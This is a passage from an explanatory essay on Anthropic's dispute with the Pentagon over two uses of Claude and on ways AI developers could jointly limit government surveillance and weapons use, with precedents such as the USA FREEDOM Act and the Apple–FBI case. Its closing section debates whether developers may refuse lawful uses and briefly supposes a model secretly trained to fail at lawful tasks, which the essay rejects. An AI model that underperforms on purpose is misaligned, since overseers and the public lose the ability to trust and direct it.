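Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two disputed uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from asking another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that "many other vendors" had never raised the same concerns. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

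Still, the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, and gave itself six months to remove it. Other parts of the government continued to want Anthropic's technology, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use its Mythos model by April.

People at rival companies supported Anthropic in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations also filed a brief, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Judge Lin cited briefs from trade associations and 38 AI workers as evidence that the government's measures would discourage others from speaking. The Pentagon did not dispute this point, so the briefs probably didn't decide the case. Anthropic lost in Washington despite 15 supporting briefs, a number that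 The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes from Anthropic's petition.

The trade associations complained about cancelled contracts and feared that their members could be next. Companies that disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree that the government shouldn't punish a supplier without a fair procedure. A joint brief is therefore easier to organise than a joint refusal, but it protects suppliers more directly than it protects people under surveillance.

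### What companies can do together

#### Support laws that limit governments

A law can overcome the substitution problem because it binds the agency, no matter which company supplies it. The best precedent began in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency was collecting. That December, eight companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, formed the Reform Government Surveillance coalition. They asked for an end to bulk data collection, stronger court oversight and permission to publish more about government demands.

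In May 2014 the coalition opposed a weakened version of a reform bill in the House of Representatives because a loophole could have allowed bulk collection of internet users' data. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to search them.

The coalition deserves only part of the credit. A federal appeals court had ruled the phone programme unlawful a month earlier, and the provision the government relied on had just expired, so Congress was under pressure to act. The Act also left most surveillance of foreigners' online communications in place. But the campaign shows that rivals can push together for limits on their own government and get some of them.

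AI developers could ask Congress to require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans, or a human decision before a weapon kills someone. Passing a law is slow, and the president can veto a bill that limits his own agencies.

#### File briefs in court

In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could endanger other customers. Dozens of companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, filed briefs supporting Apple.

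The court never ruled on Apple's objections. The day before the hearing, the government said an outsider had offered another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. The FBI got into the phone without Apple's help, so the briefs did not keep its contents private. But the FBI said the method didn't work on newer iPhones, and Apple never had to write the software. We can't tell whether the briefs influenced the government's decision.

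Court briefs are particularly well suited to challenging government orders to remove a model's limits, because they are cheap and leave the final decision to the judge. They are less useful when a government buys from a willing supplier, because there may be no lawsuit to file them in.

#### Make a common pledge

In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises" online. Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first signatories. More than 100 other companies joined later.

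The accord gave companies a way to cooperate on security advice and make joint statements about attacks by states. It has no inspectors or penalties, and it is hard to point to an attack that a government abandoned because of it. The word "innocent" gives signatories wide discretion to decide whom a government may attack. A similar pledge for AI would need to be more specific, since Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

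#### Agree on contract terms

Developers could write limits on government use of their AI into contracts. A trade association or civil-society group could publish a model clause, such as a ban on mass surveillance of citizens, and each developer could decide separately whether to use it. If developers agreed to refuse any government that rejected the clause, the agreement could be treated as a boycott under antitrust law.

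The Pentagon has already standardised its contracts in the opposite direction, requiring them to allow "any lawful use". A developer would also have trouble enforcing its own clause. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned if officials broke the contract.

#### Publish transparency reports

Internet companies publish how often governments ask for their users' data. In 2014, after several of them went to court, the US government let them publish approximate numbers of national security demands. The USA FREEDOM Act put a version of this permission into law.

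AI developers could publish which agencies buy their models, what the contracts allow and how often officials ask for exceptions. Voters and legislators would then know what to ask about. But a developer can't report what an agency does with a classified system it can't see, so Congress would have to get that information from the agency.

#### Build tools that need nobody's permission

Encryption protects people even when a government hasn't agreed to limit its surveillance. After reports in 2013 that the NSA was tapping the links Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centers abroad, both companies encrypted those links. AI developers could similarly make models that run on a user's own device, so that the developer has no conversations to hand over.

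Encryption can't stop a government from filming a protest, buying people's location data or using autonomous weapons. It also hides criminals' messages. Governments can also demand access to encrypted data. In 2025 Apple withdrew its most secure form of online backup from British users after the UK government secretly ordered it to provide access.

### Who should decide what is lawful

Voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of an AI company, so it seems wrong for companies to forbid what elected officials have allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the armed forces depend on.

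Joint refusals make this problem worse. A government can go to another developer if only one refuses, but if all of them refuse, they have a veto. This makes a joint refusal harder to defend the more effective it is. Executives who used a veto to prevent mass surveillance could later use it to keep AI from tax inspectors or from a regulator investigating their own companies. Lobbying and court briefs avoid much of this problem, because public officials still make the decision.

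One reply is that people have constitutional rights that even an elected government can't override. The Pentagon could answer that "all lawful uses" already excludes anything unconstitutional, but a court may never get to examine secret surveillance. In 2013, months before Snowden's revelations, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who sued couldn't prove that the government was likely to monitor them. The phone records programme ran for years before an appeals court found it unlawful. A developer has good reason not to rely entirely on an agency's own lawyers. The argument from constitutional rights is weaker for weapons used abroad, where foreigners have fewer rights under the US Constitution and American courts rarely intervene.

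Another reply is that the law has gaps. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. A model could combine millions of these records into a file on every citizen. If Congress has never considered this, a developer that refuses to help gives Congress time to decide. But some gaps result from a political choice or a deadlock. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate did not. A developer that refused to analyse the data would be applying a rule that Congress had considered but not passed.

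The strongest reply is that suppliers are normally free to decide what they sell. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy from somebody else, so the company did not take the decision away from the government. But a supplier's freedom has limits. Suddenly withdrawing during a war could get soldiers killed, and the Defense Production Act gives the president some power to direct industry. It is unclear whether that power includes making a developer retrain a model or drop its contract terms.

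A developer can respect both its own limits and voters' authority if it states the limits before it signs a contract, helps a customer that wants to leave, and challenges orders in court instead of secretly disobeying them. Secretly training a model to fail at lawful tasks would take the decision away from the public and confirm the Pentagon's fears.
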